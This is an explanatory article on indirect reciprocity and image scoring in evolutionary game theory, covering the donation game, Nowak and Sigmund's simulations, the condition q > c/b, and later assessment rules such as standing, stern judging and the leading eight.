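# Image scoring and indirect reciprocity: reputation, observability and cooperation

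## Donation games, reputation and what it means to be observed

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation in which the return for a helpful act comes from someone other than the recipient. For example, A helps B, and C learns of it and later helps A. Image scoring is the simplest form. Each person has an image score, which rises when they help and falls when they refuse, whatever the reason. Others consult the score before deciding whether to help. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, a review by two of the field's main theorists, Nowak and Sigmund (2005) give the everyday example of the auction site eBay, where both parties report after each transaction whether they were satisfied, and each report moves the partner's score up or down by a point.

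Biologists became interested in indirect reciprocity because humans cooperate on a large scale with non-relatives, which genetic relatedness cannot explain. Economists became interested because more and more transactions are one-off exchanges between strangers, so something must replace the long acquaintance that used to keep traders honest.

Researchers study both whether people reward those with good records and whether people behave differently when their own conduct is recorded. People may do one without the other. Someone who cares only about their own score has reason to help everyone they meet, including people with very bad records. If they cared only about the recipient's record, they would make the same choices with nobody watching.

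### The donation game

Most of the models and many of the experiments use the donation game, also called the helping game. A donor chooses whether to pay a cost c so that a recipient gains a larger benefit b. The recipient makes no choice. Both amounts may be measured in money or expected offspring, depending on the study.

When b = 3 and c = 1, a donor who helps loses 1 point and the recipient gains 3, so together they gain 2. If the donor refuses, both stay at zero. If the two are strangers who will never meet again, and nobody else will hear what happened, the donor does better by refusing, scoring 0 instead of −1.

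Players still do better by refusing when each is both donor and recipient. If both help, each nets 2 points. If both refuse, each gets nothing. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other player gains 3. Whatever the other player does, refusing is better by one point (3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1), although both would prefer mutual help to mutual refusal. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of conflict between individual and joint interest. Helping can benefit the donor only if it has later consequences.

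### Who returns the favour

In direct reciprocity, the recipient returns the help. Suppose the same two players repeat the two-role game, with a probability w of another round after each one, and each permanently stops helping once the other has refused. A player who always helps earns 2 points a round, or 2/(1 − w) in total on average. A player who refuses in the first round earns 3 points in that round and nothing afterwards. Helping is the better policy when 2/(1 − w) exceeds 3, which happens when w is greater than 1/3, the cost divided by the benefit.

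In models of indirect reciprocity, players go through many rounds but never meet the same partner twice, so a victim cannot retaliate directly against a cheat. The threat of withdrawn help could in principle still work, but Nowak and Sigmund explain why its crude versions fail. If players stop helping everyone as soon as somebody refuses them, the punishment falls mostly on innocent people and reaches the original offender only after many rounds. If everybody stops helping at the first refusal anywhere in the population, a single mistake ends cooperation for all. Players therefore need to direct retaliation at the offender, which requires information about individuals.

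Reputation can make helping worthwhile. If helping today raises by p the chance that a third party later gives the donor 3 points, the donor's expected gain exceeds the 1 point given up whenever p is above 1/3. The arithmetic resembles that of the repeated game, but p depends on what other people know and how they respond to it. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* says that direct reciprocity draws on each individual's own memories of a partner, while indirect reciprocity draws on the collective memory of a group. The biologist David Haig put it more briefly, saying that direct reciprocity needs a face and indirect reciprocity needs a name, a line that Milinski (2016) uses as an epigraph in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*.

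The phrase "indirect reciprocity" also covers a different habit, passing on help one has received, as when somebody holds a door for us and we hold it for the next person. Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, follow the usual labels, calling kindness to those who were kind to others "downstream" and kindness from those who have received it "upstream". Stevens and Duque (2016) reserve "indirect reciprocity" for the downstream kind and call the other "generalized reciprocity".

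The two kinds need different explanations. Donors who favour people with good records give everyone a reason to acquire one, but donors who pass help on give no such reason, since a player can take the 3 points, keep the 1 point needed to help the next person, and lose nothing. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016), in *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, accordingly describe upstream cooperation as unsustainable in theory, even though field observations and laboratory experiments have found chains of it. Milinski cites exceptions to this theoretical result, in which upstream cooperation emerges and lasts when individuals interact repeatedly in small groups. The main danger in interpreting evidence on image scoring is mistaking upstream reciprocity for a response to the recipient's record. People who have just received a donation are more likely to give one, so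 experiments must separate the effect of receiving help from the effect of the recipient's record. From here on, "indirect reciprocity" means the form that rewards people for having helped others, unless the text says otherwise.

### The idea before 1998

Darwin thought that praise and blame from others guide how people help. The modern theory begins with the biologist Robert Trivers, whose *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971) showed how natural selection can work against cheats who take help and do not return it. Trivers applied the model to cleaning symbioses between animals, warning cries in birds and human exchange. His theory centers on direct reciprocity, but he also noticed that third parties can return help. He called this "generalized reciprocity", a term that Stevens and Duque now use for something else. Richard Alexander, an evolutionary biologist at the University of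 Michigan, introduced the term "indirect reciprocity" for such returns in the 1970s. In a note in *A Biological Interpretation of Moral Systems* (1985), he concedes that he had missed Trivers's term.

Meanwhile the economist Robert Sugden had worked out an explicit rule for tracking reputations. In his 1986 model, as Milinski summarises it, everybody starts in good standing, and players lose it only by failing to help someone who is in good standing. The standing rules that later competed with image scoring descend from this model. *Stern-Judging*, a later modelling paper, credits Sugden and another economist, Michihiro Kandori, with studying the same mechanism as "community enforcement" before biologists built evolutionary models of it.

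Alexander's 1987 book *The Biology of Moral Systems* argued that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity, which arises when direct reciprocity takes place before "an interested audience". In his 1985 diagram of the process, A helps B, and B helps A in return. C, who has been watching, then helps B, expecting B to repay C too. So C is choosing a partner for future direct exchange, and B's reputation only starts the relationship. Observer Tit For Tat, a strategy from 1992, follows the same logic. It refuses to help in the first round if the partner was last seen refusing a third party, and from then on copies the partner's previous move.

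Sigmund (2015) points out in *The basis of morality* that later modellers found the system works even without that second meeting. C helps a helper whom C will never see again, and D, who observed this, helps C. Sigmund also notes that the term "indirect reciprocity" has narrowed. Alexander counted punishment, rewards from society at large and even the success of one's group among the returns, whereas the term now generally refers to the long-term benefits of being known as an altruist.

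In 1989 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled indirect reciprocity without reputations, with help passing round a loop from A to B to C and back to A. They found that it worked only if the loops were small, closed and long-lasting, because one refusal anywhere stops the return. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, attributed this pessimistic result to the absence of image scores, which their own model included. That explanation seems right but incomplete. With image scores, anyone who knows a person's record can return the help, so it no longer depends on a fixed chain of people.

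### Acting on a record and judging an act

Any reputation system involves deciding how to act towards a person with a given record and, separately, how to judge an act one has seen. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) treats these two decisions as the strategic core of the subject. Modellers call the first an action rule, the second an assessment rule, and the two together a social norm.

*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) uses a notation in which a reputation X is either good (G) or bad (B), and an action A is either helping (C, for cooperate) or refusing (D, for defect). The action rule S(X) gives the donor's choice when the recipient has reputation X. The assessment rule R(X, A) gives the probability that observers regard the donor as good after the donor does A to a recipient with reputation X. The discriminator, a player central to the theory,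 helps good recipients and refuses bad ones, so S(G) = C and S(B) = D.

Image scoring sets R to 1 after any act of help and to 0 after any refusal, regardless of the recipient's reputation X. Changing R(B, D) from 0 to 1 gives a simple version of Sugden's standing, in which refusing to help someone with a bad reputation leaves the donor with a good one.

Suppose Ben has a bad reputation and Anna, a discriminator, refuses to help him. Under image scoring, Anna now has a bad reputation too. Under standing, she keeps her good reputation because her refusal was justified. Anna behaves the same way in both cases, so an experimenter who sees her refuse Ben learns something about her action rule but nothing about how her community judges people. To learn that, the experimenter has to see whether another member, Carla, helps Anna when she next needs it.

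The two assessment rules also require different information. Image scoring uses only first-order information, which is what the donor did. Standing also uses second-order information, which is the recipient's reputation. A third-order rule adds the donor's own earlier reputation.

The number of possible rules grows quickly as they take more information into account. If a rule considers only whether the donor gives, there are 2² = 4 ways to assign the labels good and bad, and Nowak and Sigmund observe that only the one that calls donors good if they give makes sense. Adding the recipient's reputation produces four situations to judge and 2⁴ = 16 rules. Adding the donor's reputation as well produces eight situations and 2⁸ = 256 rules. An action rule based on both players' reputations must cover four situations, so there are 16 possible action rules. Combining these with the 256 rules for assigning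 labels gives 16 × 256 = 4,096 possible norms, even when reputations have only two values.

### Selection and stability

In evolutionary models, strategies that earn more become more common, either because successful individuals leave more offspring or because others imitate them. The players need not reason about the game. In the simulations Nowak and Sigmund published in 1998, players leave offspring in proportion to their total payoff.

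A small calculation shows how this works against unconditional cooperators. Suppose half of a large population always helps and the other half, the defectors, never does. Each player acts once as donor and once as recipient, with b = 3 and c = 1, and everyone gets 1 extra point to keep the totals positive. Both types receive 1.5 points of help on average, but cooperators lose 1 point by helping, so they finish with 1.5 points and defectors with 2.5. If reproduction is proportional to payoff, defectors make up 62.5 per cent of the next generation and about 76 per cent of the one after. Defectors keep spreading even though the average payoff falls, because selection depends on how individuals' payoffs compare with one another, not on how well the population could have done.

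A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Defection is stable against unconditional cooperation because a lone cooperator among defectors loses 1 point and gets nothing back. But unconditional cooperation is not stable against defection, since a lone defector among cooperators gains 3 points while everyone else nets 2.

In a population of discriminators who all have good records, an unconditional cooperator behaves as they do and earns the same, so selection does not remove it and its numbers can drift upward by chance. Stability concerns only what happens once a strategy is common, so it does not explain how the strategy became common. A bad outcome, such as universal defection, can also be stable.

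### Two meanings of "public" and "private"

The literature uses "public" and "private" for two largely unrelated distinctions. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) assumes that reputations are "public", meaning that all observers hold the same view of each person. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) likewise contrasts public consensus with private assessment, in which each observer keeps an opinion that may differ from other observers'. But Milinski says that the players in an early experiment interacted "in public", meaning that the others could see their choices.

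The words used here for the first distinction are shared and private opinions. For the second they are recorded and unrecorded decisions, where a decision counts as recorded if it can become known to people who may later respond to it. The two can vary independently:

| | Shared opinions | Private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded decision** | A website posts the refusal and everybody reads the same score | Some villagers saw the refusal, others heard a garbled story, and they disagree about the person |
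| **Unrecorded decision** | The posted score stays as it was | Each villager goes on thinking what they thought before |

A decision can be anonymous and still be recorded. In the experiment Milinski describes, students played under pseudonyms and collected their money in a way that hid who they were, but every choice appeared next to the pseudonym for later donors to read. Others can also see a decision without it counting towards the player's later reputation. In another experiment he reviews, by Semmann and colleagues, each player had two names, only one of which carried over into a later game where other players could reward a good reputation. The group saw the choices made under both names, but choices made under the other name were not on the player's record in the later game.

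The observability effect is the difference in cooperation between recorded and unrecorded decisions, other things equal. People most often explain it by reputation concern, the wish to act so that others judge one well. Alexander expected something similar in 1985. He thought that generosity would shrink in societies of strangers, where nobody stigmatises those who fail to help or rewards those who do, and that people probably give some kinds of aid to strangers "only when friends or associates will know".

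In the formal models, the action rule S(X) depends on the recipient's reputation, and fuller versions add the donor's own, but neither version accounts for whether anyone will find out what the donor does. A discriminator therefore refuses a recipient with a bad reputation whether or not anyone is watching. These models can be used to test whether rewarding good records survives selection. Deriving an effect of observability would require a donor's rule that also depends on what the donor knows about being observed.

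## The first image-scoring models and their condition for cooperation

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, used computer simulations to test whether players who consult image scores can compete with players who never help. A longer companion paper, *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, reduced the model to two scores to answer the question algebraically.

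### The simulation

The simulated population has 100 players, each with a score that starts at 0 and stays between −5 and +5. A strategy is a whole number k, and a player with strategy k helps whenever the recipient's score is at least k. A player with k = −5 therefore helps everyone, and a player with k = +6 helps nobody. The strategies in between are discriminators, which are stricter when k is higher.

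In each generation the computer draws 125 random pairs of one donor and one recipient. If the donor helps, the donor loses 0.1 points and the recipient gains 1 point. The donor's image score rises by one for helping and falls by one for refusing. Players who earn more points leave more offspring, who inherit the strategy k but not the image score.

A player takes part in only 2.5 interactions on average, so two players rarely meet twice, and a chain of favours rarely leads back to the player who started it. Direct reciprocity therefore cannot explain any cooperation that appears.

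Nowak and Sigmund call strategies with k of 0 or less cooperative, because newborns have a score of 0. If everyone has k = 1, the first donor refuses because nobody has earned a score of 1 yet, and every later donor refuses for the same reason. If everyone has k = 0, every donor helps, so no score ever drops below 0.

The illustrated run began with a random mix of strategies. After 10 generations, k = −1, 0, +2 and +5 had all become more common. After 20 generations, k = −4, −1 and 0 dominated. By generation 150 almost every player had k = 0, and by generation 166 every other strategy was extinct. The k = 0 strategy is the strictest of the cooperative strategies. It helps newcomers but refuses anyone who has refused more often than they have helped.

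A single strategy took over, as expected, because without mutation a strategy that dies out cannot return. Nowak and Sigmund's more interesting finding was that cooperation won more often when each generation had more interactions. The benefit of help in these runs was ten times its cost, a much higher ratio than in the examples so far, which have used b = 3 and c = 1.

### The cycle of cooperation and defection

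With mutation, no strategy wins permanently. Nowak and Sigmund gave each offspring a 0.001 chance of having a random strategy instead of its parent's, raised the number of pairs to 300 per generation and ran the simulation for ten million generations. Populations of players with k = 0 or −1 lasted a long time, but eventually players with k = −4 or −5, who help practically everyone, spread among them. Defectors with k = 4 or 5 then invaded. Strict discriminators later displaced the defectors, and the cycle began again.

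The generous players spread by random drift, since they earn the same as discriminators while everyone has a good score. As the share of discriminators falls, fewer donors refuse to help players with bad scores, so defectors lose less help. Eventually they gain more by never helping than they lose in help from others, and they multiply. Discriminators do badly when they are few and surrounded by defectors, so they take over again only if chance first makes them numerous enough.

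Nowak and Sigmund checked this account by removing unconditional cooperators from the simulation. Cooperative populations then persisted much longer. So unconditional cooperators do the most to undermine cooperation in this model, because they help defectors as readily as they help anyone else.

Cooperation could prevail even when players had only about two interactions in their lives. A defector with two interactions has only a one in four chance of suffering for a refusal, because it must first be a donor and then a recipient, each with probability 1/2. This weak threat could still work because a player who is refused help loses ten times what a donor gives up by helping, so refusals need not be punished very often.

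### Fewer observers

Up to this point every player knew every score. In further simulations, only the recipient and an average of ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act. Each player kept their own scores for the others and gave strangers a score of 0. Two players could therefore hold different scores for the same person, a complication developed much further in later models of private opinions.

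Nowak and Sigmund compared three group sizes. They drew ten pairs per player in each generation, so players averaged 20 interactions regardless of group size.

| Players in the group | Approximate share of the group watching each act | Average share of players with cooperative strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | one half | 90% |
| 50 | one fifth | 47% |
| 100 | one tenth | 18% |

The last column counts strategies with k of 0 or less, averaged over ten million generations. It does not count acts of help.

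Nowak and Sigmund attribute the decline to a lack of information. Ten onlookers are half of a group of 20 but only a tenth of a group of 100, so a defector in the larger group meets many donors who know nothing about its past behavior. Groups of 100 had long periods of cooperation when everybody knew every score, so size alone does not prevent cooperation.

Direct reciprocity, which the first simulation was designed to exclude, is probably a second cause. Recipients always see what the donor did to them, so players who meet again can refuse someone who earlier refused them. With 20 players and 200 pairs per generation, any two players meet about once on average, and many meet twice or more. With 100 players and 1,000 pairs, the average is only about 0.2 meetings. The 90% figure may therefore somewhat overstate how much cooperation indirect reciprocity produces.

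### Donors who look at their own score

All these strategies ignore the donor's own score. A donor with a poor score might want to improve it, and one with an excellent score might feel able to refuse help once. Nowak and Sigmund tried two ways of taking the donor's score into account, each with a second number, h, that applies to that score.

Under an "AND" strategy, the donor helps if the recipient's score is at least k and the donor's own score is below h. With full information, the most common strategy had k = 0 and h = 1. A player who follows it starts at a score of 0, helps and rises to 1, then refuses and drops back to 0, and so on. The player's score never becomes negative, so others with k = 0 always help this player, who helps only every other time as donor. In the simulation, donors helped in 55% of interactions, close to the 50% that this alternation would produce.

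In groups of 20 where only ten onlookers saw each act, the most common AND strategy had k = 0 and h = 4, and donors helped in 57% of interactions. Players now kept helping until their score was well above what they needed. Nowak and Sigmund explain that only some of the group sees any one good deed, so players benefit from doing several.

Under an "OR" strategy, the donor helps if the recipient's score is at least k or if the donor's own score is below h. Players with a low score therefore help anyone in order to raise it. Cooperation was higher with this strategy, at 70% with full information and 80% with limited information. But the indiscriminate help also went to defectors, and defection became the most common single strategy.

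Strategies based only on the donor's own score produced less than 0.1% cooperation. If no donor looks at the recipient's score, a good score brings no help and each donation is a pure loss, so selection removes the players who care about their record. In these models, concern for one's own record can therefore benefit a player only where others reward good records.

### Deriving the condition q > c/b

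Nowak and Sigmund reduced the scores to two, good and bad, for their algebraic analysis. Everyone starts with a good score, and after that a player's score depends on their last act as a donor. In each round a player is the donor or the recipient with equal probability. Another round follows with probability w, so a lifetime has 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. A discriminator knows a given recipient's score with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good.

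*Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) uses a version of the argument in which cooperators recognise a defector with probability q. If there is one defector among many discriminators, and everyone acts once as donor and once as recipient, a discriminator loses c as donor and gains b as recipient. The defector loses nothing and gains b only if the donor fails to recognise them, for an average gain of (1 − q)b. Discriminators do better if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

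This shortcut leaves out time, so unlike the full model, it does not account for defectors who still have a good score because they have not yet had the chance to refuse anyone.

Take a large population of discriminators again, with a single defector. The discriminators all have good scores and always help one another, so each earns (b − c)/2 per round on average. The defector's score stays good until their first turn as donor. The chance that this turn has not come before round n is (1/2)^(n−1). In round n, then, the defector expects

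(b/2) × [1 − q + q(1/2)^(n−1)].

Here 1 − q covers donors who do not know the score, and the other term covers donors who know it but find it still good. Subtracting this from (b − c)/2 gives the discriminator's lead over the defector in round n:

½ × [bq(1 − (1/2)^(n−1)) − c].

In the first round the discriminators' lead is −c/2, because helping lowers the donor's payoff and nobody has a bad score yet. In later rounds the lead rises towards (bq − c)/2. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.5, it is −0.5, −0.125, +0.0625 and +0.156 in the first four rounds and approaches +0.25. If bq is smaller than c, the lead is negative in every round, so discriminators fall further behind the longer they live. Cooperation therefore requires q > c/b.

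It also requires enough rounds for the later gains to repay the early losses. Weighting each round by the chance that the players reach it, the defector has already been a donor in a fraction w/(2 − w) of rounds. The discriminators' total lead is positive when

bq × w/(2 − w) > c.

Rearranging this in terms of the average number of rounds gives the second condition that Nowak and Sigmund state:

1/(1 − w) > (bq + c)/(bq − c).

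For b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.5/0.5 = 5, so players need more than five rounds on average. At five rounds, w = 0.8 and the fraction w/(2 − w) is 2/3. A defector then loses help worth 3 × 0.5 × 2/3 = 1, which equals the cost they save, so neither type has an advantage. In the simulation, where b = 1, c = 0.1 and q = 1, the threshold is only about 1.2 rounds, which is why cooperation survived there despite such short lives.

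### How many discriminators it takes

These two conditions concern a population that already consists of discriminators. In a mixed population only the discriminators withhold help from bad players, so a defector's loss shrinks in proportion to their share, x. Putting qx in place of q in the last inequality but one gives

x > c(2 − w)/(bwq).

This substitution compares defectors with unconditional cooperators, who always have a good score. But Nowak and Sigmund show that discriminators and defectors also do equally well at this share. Defectors take over below it and die out above it.

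With b = 3, c = 1, q = 1 and w = 0.8, the threshold is 1.2/2.4, so discriminators must make up more than 50% of the population. The next table gives the results of the two formulas for other values of q, with the same b and c.

| Chance q of knowing a score | Average rounds needed for discriminators to be stable | Share of discriminators needed if lives average 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 2 | more than 41% |
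| 0.75 | more than 2.6 | more than 54% |
| 0.5 | more than 5 | more than 81% |
| 0.4 | more than 11 | impossible |
| 1/3 or less | no number is enough | impossible |

The requirements rise steeply as q falls towards 1/3. Even at q = 0.5, which comfortably meets the basic condition, selection favours discriminators only once they make up four-fifths of the players.

Like any stability condition, q > c/b does not explain how cooperation begins. A lone discriminator among defectors gains nothing by keeping a good score, because nobody else rewards good scores. This difficulty hardly arose in the first simulation, because cooperative strategies made up about half of the random starting population.

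When the discriminators' share is above the threshold, selection removes the defectors and leaves a mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators. Nothing stabilizes this mixture, so its proportions drift randomly until the discriminators' share falls below the threshold and the next defectors to appear take over. This is the same cycle seen in the simulations. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, reached the same conclusion about a version in which players occasionally fail to make an intended donation. Cooperation can last for some time, but random shocks eventually end it.

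### Why frequent invasions can protect cooperation

The companion paper also considers a variant of the cycle in which everyone plays exactly two rounds, acts as both donor and recipient in each, and knows all scores. The share of discriminators now has two thresholds, c/(b − c) and 2c/b, which are 1/2 and 2/3 for b = 3 and c = 1.

If discriminators make up more than 2/3 of a population without defectors, any defectors who appear decline at once. If they make up less than 1/2, the defectors win. Between these fractions, defectors spread at first, but discriminators also gain on unconditional cooperators because they don't give up payoff to help players who have already refused to help. Eventually there are so many discriminators that the defectors die out, and the population is then better protected against defectors than before.

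Frequent invasions by defectors therefore keep raising the share of discriminators, whereas during a long period without invasions, drift may take that share below 1/2. Nowak and Sigmund observe that defectors can win only if they invade rarely enough. This result depends on the number of rounds being fixed. When Nowak and Sigmund instead used a constant probability of another round, the two thresholds merged and the protective zone between them disappeared.

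### Trusting strangers

The companion paper lets discriminators' willingness to help strangers evolve rather than assuming it. One type of discriminator helps an unknown recipient with probability p, and another does so with a different probability. A player who helps in the first round loses c but earns a good score, so any discriminator who is their donor in the next round gives them help worth b. The more trusting type does better whenever the two types together make up more than c/b of the population.

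With b = 3 and c = 1, that means more than a third. Mutants with successively higher values of p can then replace one another until p reaches 1. Nowak and Sigmund compare the first donation to an entrance fee for the club of good players. The argument is limited, however, because the first donation is worthwhile only if the club already has enough members.

### The same inequality in other models

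The inequality q > c/b also appears under quite different assumptions, which suggests that it does not depend on the details of the 1998 set-up. In *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, Nakamura and Masuda (2011) allowed observers as well as donors to lack information about the recipient. They searched all the assessment rules that use the donor's act and what the observer knows about the recipient. When donor and observer either both knew the recipient's reputation or both did not, three rules could sustain cooperation, and each required q > c/b. None of the three is image scoring, so the inequality is not specific to image scoring. The model has no separate condition on the number of rounds because every player plays many games.

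Sigmund gives a stricter condition, c < qwb(1 − ε), where ε is the probability that an intended donation fails. It has w where the 1998 formula has w/(2 − w). The companion paper also has w, in a version of the model where everyone is a donor in every round, so defectors reveal themselves at once. With b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, donors must know roughly 44% of scores, compared with 33% under the simple condition.

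Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, found a similar condition for reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their behaviour in response to their own rewards and do not reproduce or imitate one another. Under image scoring, discriminating is stable if and only if γq > c/b, where γ is the weight an agent gives to future rewards. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.5, γ must exceed 2/3. Discounting the future heavily therefore has much the same effect as having a short expected life.

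That result is limited in scope because agents in the simulation Geng and colleagues ran always refused bad recipients and learned only whether to help good ones. They therefore could not drift into unconditional cooperation, which is what causes cooperation to collapse in the 1998 model.

### The parallel with Hamilton's rule

In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour helping a relative if r > c/b, where r is the relatedness of donor and recipient, roughly the probability that they share a given gene by descent. With b = 3 and c = 1, relatedness must exceed 1/3, so the condition holds for full siblings (1/2) but not for first cousins (1/8). Nowak and Sigmund call their condition remarkably similar, with acquaintanceship in place of relatedness. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) describes their condition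 as natural because of this parallel.

The two rules are alike in that helping spreads only if its benefit goes disproportionately to the right recipients, and r and q measure how well donors direct it. In simple models of kin selection, helpers outcompete non-helpers at any frequency once r exceeds c/b. Discriminators with q above c/b still need long enough lives and a large enough share of the population. Unlike relatedness, which follows from descent, q depends on how many people watch and talk, and the simulations with ten onlookers show how easily it can fall as a group grows. Nowak and Sigmund suggest that language helped counter this, because it lets people learn about conduct they have not seen.

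The condition q > c/b also does not predict that people help more when others are watching, because discriminators follow the same rule whether or not they are watched. A higher q makes that rule more likely to survive selection over many generations. The inequality therefore concerns differences between populations, whereas an observability effect is a difference in how the same people behave when watched and when unwatched.

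### What the idealisations leave out

The models assume that q is the same for every pair and at every age. Sigmund thinks this unlikely, since people come to know more of their neighbours over time. The simplification makes cooperation look weaker than it might be. He cites several later models in which suitable assumptions about growing acquaintance make the drifting mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators stable and able to repel defectors.

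He also objects to the short memory of the two-score model, in which one refusal cancels any number of earlier good deeds. Most of us would not think badly of a generous person after a single refusal, and might well assume that the recipient had deserved it. A single refusal matters less in the simulation with scores from −5 to +5, where it lowers a player at +4 only to +3. Whether the refusal changes how a discriminator with k = 0 treats the player therefore depends on the player's earlier record.

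Other simplifications favour indirect reciprocity. In the analytical model, players never meet again, so they cannot use strategies based on personal experience. Sigmund reports Roberts's objection that this is implausible in small populations, and that such strategies supersede image scoring if the same people meet often enough. Cooperation in the simulations was also highest in small groups, where reputations stay well known but tend to be less necessary.

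Players in the models sometimes lack information about each other, but they never deceive each other, for example by spreading false rumours about a rival or staging good deeds for an audience. Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged that real indirect reciprocity is open to deception and manipulation, but left these out to study the basic mechanism.

They also acknowledged the problem that discriminators damage their own scores when they refuse to help bad recipients. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theorists came to doubt that image scoring could keep cooperation stable when players sometimes fail to give the help they intended.

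## Models showing why image scoring can fail, and the rules proposed instead

The main objection to image scoring is that refusing to help someone with a bad score can leave a discriminator worse off. This choice never arises in a population of discriminators who never make mistakes, because nobody has a bad score. Suppose that everyone discriminates, every donor knows every score, and a score depends only on the player's last act as donor. Helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 3 (c = 1, b = 3). Anna, who has a good score, meets Ben, who has a bad one. If she refuses to help him, she keeps 1 point but gets a bad score, so the next donor she meets will deny her help worth 3 points. Helping Ben therefore leaves her 2 points better off than refusing, whatever his score is.

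This assumes that Anna is a recipient once before her next turn as donor, which is the average when roles are assigned at random. If donors know her score only with probability q, a bad score reduces her payoff by bq on average, so she does better by helping when bq > c. This is the same as the 1998 condition, and it doesn't depend on the recipient's score, so a player who has reason to help good recipients has equal reason to help bad ones. *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) makes the general point that, because the recipient's score doesn't affect the donor's future, helping some people and refusing others is optimal only for a donor who is indifferent between helping and refusing.

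The biologists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein based their 2001 critique, *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, on this objection. They considered players who look only at their own score, helping anyone when it needs raising and refusing anyone when it is high enough. These players can invade a population of image-scoring discriminators, because they keep the score that brings them help and never lower it by refusing a bad recipient when it needs raising.

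Players who help only to protect their own score cannot sustain cooperation by themselves, as Nowak and Sigmund's simulations had already shown. Under image scoring, these players displace discriminators, so fewer donors withhold help from people with bad scores. A good score then loses its value, and defectors can spread.

### What errors do

Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, showed that image scoring cannot sustain cooperation once players make mistakes. Suppose 5% of intended donations fail. After one round, one player in twenty has a bad score by accident. Discriminators who meet these players refuse them, get bad scores for it, and are then refused too. If donors look only at a recipient's last act, the share of players with good scores shrinks by 5% every round. It drops below a half after 14 rounds and below a tenth after 45. Berger and Grüne (2014), in *Evolutionary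 Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, showed that with any positive error rate the decline continues until everyone refuses to donate.

Unconditional cooperators do better than discriminators during this decline because they lose a good score only when their donations fail, while discriminators also lose it each time they refuse somebody. In the 1998 model, unconditional cooperators became common only by chance. With errors, selection favours them as long as enough discriminators remain to reward a good score, and defectors can then exploit them.

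### Four ways to judge a refusal

The standing rule removes the penalty for a justified refusal. Other rules also use the recipient's reputation, and the next table compares four rules. Under all four, observers approve of helping a good recipient and disapprove of refusing one, so the rules differ only in how observers judge acts towards bad recipients.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
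|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Suppose again that Anna refuses Ben, and that Carla is the next donor Anna meets. Under image scoring, Anna now has a bad score, so Carla refuses her and gets a bad score too. The next donor to meet Carla then refuses her and also gets a bad score, unless Carla has first helped someone with a good score.

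Under simple standing, Anna remains good and Carla helps her. Only Ben's reputation is damaged, and he can restore it by helping a good recipient. Anna would also have remained good if she had helped Ben, so refusing saves her 1 point without harming her reputation.

Stern judging gives Anna a stronger reason to refuse, because helping Ben would give her a bad reputation. She would lose 1 point by donating and then miss out on the 3 points that Carla would otherwise have given her.

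Under shunning, Anna gets a bad reputation whether or not she donates to Ben, so she has no reason to donate and refuses him. Carla then refuses Anna and gets a bad reputation as well.

The next table gives figures for these cases, with b = 3 and c = 1. The last column is calculated from the equation for the long-run share of good players in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, for a population of discriminators in which 2% of judgements are wrong.

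| Assessment rule | Anna's gain from helping Ben instead of refusing | Long-run share of players with good reputations |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | +2 | 50% |
| Simple standing | −1 | 98% |
| Stern judging | −4 | 98% |
| Shunning | −1 | 50% |

A rule has to give players a reason to discriminate without destroying the reputations of those who do. Shunning does only the first. Among discriminators it produces the same scores as image scoring, since both rules give a bad reputation for every refusal. The share of players with good reputations is 50% under both rules at any error rate, because mistakes in a donor's favour offset mistakes against the donor. If the only mistakes are donations that fail, nothing restores good reputations and the share falls to zero under both rules. Under simple standing, it settles at about 95% when 5% of donations fail.

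The drawback of standing is that Carla can judge Anna's refusal only if she knows Ben's reputation. That depends on whom Ben refused and on that person's reputation, and so on back through earlier encounters. Clark and colleagues think that many groups could not keep track of this without central records or some visible mark on people in bad standing. Berger and Grüne add that people have to pass on such reputations truthfully by word of mouth. They cite a model by Suzuki and Kimura in which cooperation is impossible if people lose even slightly by building or spreading reputations, since each person would rather leave that work to others.

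### The leading eight

In work published in 2004 and developed in 2006, the theoretical biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all 4,096 norms that use the reputations of both donor and recipient, rather than comparing a few hand-picked rules. They tested whether a population following each norm cooperates almost all the time when errors are rare and resists every alternative action rule. Eight norms stood out and are now known as the "leading eight".

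None of the eight rules is first-order. Simple standing and stern judging use only second-order information, while the other six also use the donor's earlier reputation.

*Exact conditions* lists four principles that the eight rules share. Good donors help good recipients and remain good. Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. Good donors may refuse bad recipients without harming their reputations. Bad donors can redeem themselves by helping good recipients. Image scoring and shunning violate only the principle of justified refusal.

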